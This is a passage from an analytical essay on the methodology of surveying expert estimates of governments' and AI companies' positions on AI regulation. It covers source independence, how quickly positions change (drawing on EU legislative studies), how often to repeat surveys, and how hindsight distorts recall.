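Foreign researchers often use officials' speeches, official documents and Chinese scholars to infer what the Chinese government wants. The scholars can be well informed. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), for example, comes from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has held an expert dialogue with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since 2019.

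Chinese scholars writing in public may add little independent evidence. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a commentary on the leaders' May summit in Beijing, describes the meeting as promoting a "constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability", a phrase that also appears in Xinhua's reports. A researcher who counted Xinhua, Fudan and a ministry speech as three sources might be counting one official line three times.

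Commentaries like these don't score positions, so the main way to check them is to see what the governments do next. One contributor to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum from Stanford's DigiChina, thought that new institutions were an important and underrated result of the May summit. In September the two governments agreed on a regular AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, and endorsed a Board of Trade. These agreements support that view so far, but it concerns China's willingness to talk and doesn't show where China stands on any rule for frontier models.

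Dissent is even harder to measure. Outsiders know that the Treasury and the Commerce Department differed over chips because Bessent spoke about it. Foreign experts might never learn of a similar dispute between Chinese ministries, so a low dissent score for China would mostly reflect secrecy. For most issues, the honest answer is "I don't know", and a wide range is better than a single number.

### How often positions move

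Arregui and colleagues followed 1,000 positions from the Commission's proposal to the eve of the law's adoption, and 512 of them changed. The average change was 22 points out of 100 across all 1,000 positions, and about 43 points among those that changed. On the testing scale, 43 points is almost the distance from publishing test results to requiring a licence.

One dispute was over banning words such as "light" and "mild" on tobacco products. The Netherlands and Portugal first wanted to ban only "light" (25 on the scale), and both finished at 80, close to a ban on all such terms. Denmark, Finland and four other governments didn't change their positions.

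In 92% of the shifts, the actor moved towards the outcome that the compromise model predicted. A survey late in a negotiation will therefore find actors closer together than they were at the start. Even so, an actor's initial position was the best forecast of its final one, with an average error of 22 points, compared with 25 for assuming that everyone would move to the compromise. Actors probably moved more than these figures suggest, because the researchers counted an actor that moved and then moved back as stable.

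Broader positions last longer. The Chapel Hill team has run seven surveys in 25 years, and Rovny and colleagues describe continuity as the dominant trend. Most party families kept fairly stable positions on European integration from 1999 to 2024.

In AI policy, even broad positions have changed within months. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, largely a transparency law, in 2025. By June 2026 its chief executive was writing that transparency alone was no longer enough, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. In August OpenAI slowed its Astra model, while Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this "a bit of a script flip", because Anthropic had usually been the more cautious company in public. Someone relying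 on a survey from that spring would probably have expected the reverse.

The Trump administration came to give the dangers of AI more priority without changing its position on testing, so a survey of positions would have missed the change. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised to remove burdensome regulation. In February 2026 the dangers of AI "hardly" registered in the White House and Congress, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). Four months later Trump signed the order on voluntary checks. Voluntary checks create no legal duty, so the White House stayed at 0 on the testing scale throughout.

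### How often to repeat the survey

The EU figures allow a rough calculation. The tobacco directive took 19 months from proposal to adoption. If a typical law takes 18 months, and positions change at a steady rate until 51.2% of them have moved, then:

> share of positions unchanged after *m* months = 0.488^(m/18)

Multiplying the share that has changed by 43 points gives the average error that comes from using an old survey.

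| Age of the survey | Positions that have changed | Average error from age |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 11% | 5 points |
| 6 months | 21% | 9 points |
| 12 months | 38% | 16 points |

If AI policy resembles EU policymaking, the experts' estimates probably contain about 8 points of error. The survey's age causes about as much error after six months and twice as much after a year. Repeating the survey at least twice a year is therefore sensible while lawmakers are working on a bill. Between bills, once a year may be enough.

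Positions tend to change when something happens, such as OpenAI's accident in July, rather than at a steady rate. A survey in early October would have been out of date within weeks, when Anthropic's draft bill leaked. Researchers could add a survey of two or three questions after certain events, and list those events in advance so that nobody can choose a convenient moment. The list should include a new bill, a leaked draft, a serious accident and a change of leader. It should also include a new Congress, because the House's position can change when new members take office in January.

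When researchers survey more often, the small changes they find may be noise. If each estimate has a typical error of 8 points, the difference between two estimates has a typical error of about 11, so a company that seems to have moved by less than about 22 points may not have moved at all. Asking the same experts each time helps, since someone who reads the scale strictly in May will probably do so in November too. Researchers can also ask the experts whether the company has moved since May and what the evidence is.

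### Why researchers can't just ask later

Running a single survey after the law has passed, and asking experts what each actor wanted at the beginning, would save money but risks inaccurate answers because the experts already know the outcome. Someone who saw Company A vote for a rule at 60 may struggle to remember that the company began at 30, or may assume that it always wanted something like 60. The company has a reason to encourage this mistake, because it would rather people thought it had won.

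Small errors of memory can make a forecasting model look better than it is. The five invented actors stand at 10, 30, 40, 70 and 90, and the plain average forecasts 48. If the final rule is at 60, the forecast misses by 12 points. Suppose that experts interviewed afterwards remember every position as a quarter closer to the outcome than it was. They report 22.5, 37.5, 45, 67.5 and 82.5, which average 51, so the forecast misses by only 9. The experts' hindsight has cut the model's error by a quarter. Any EU interview held after the outcome was known could have had this effect. Arregui and colleagues also relied on participants for the initial positions, and checked only some of them against documents.

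A survey should ask about a date before it was announced, so the experts have to look back. If the gap is only a week or two, they will learn little in between. For longer gaps, researchers can require evidence from the time the question covers and exclude any answer that relies on a later event.

They can also measure the problem by asking the same experts in the December survey where Company A stood in June and comparing the answers with what those experts wrote in June. If a weaker draft has leaked in the meantime and experts who answered 75 in June now put the June position at 60, the 15-point difference is an estimate of how much hindsight has distorted their memories.
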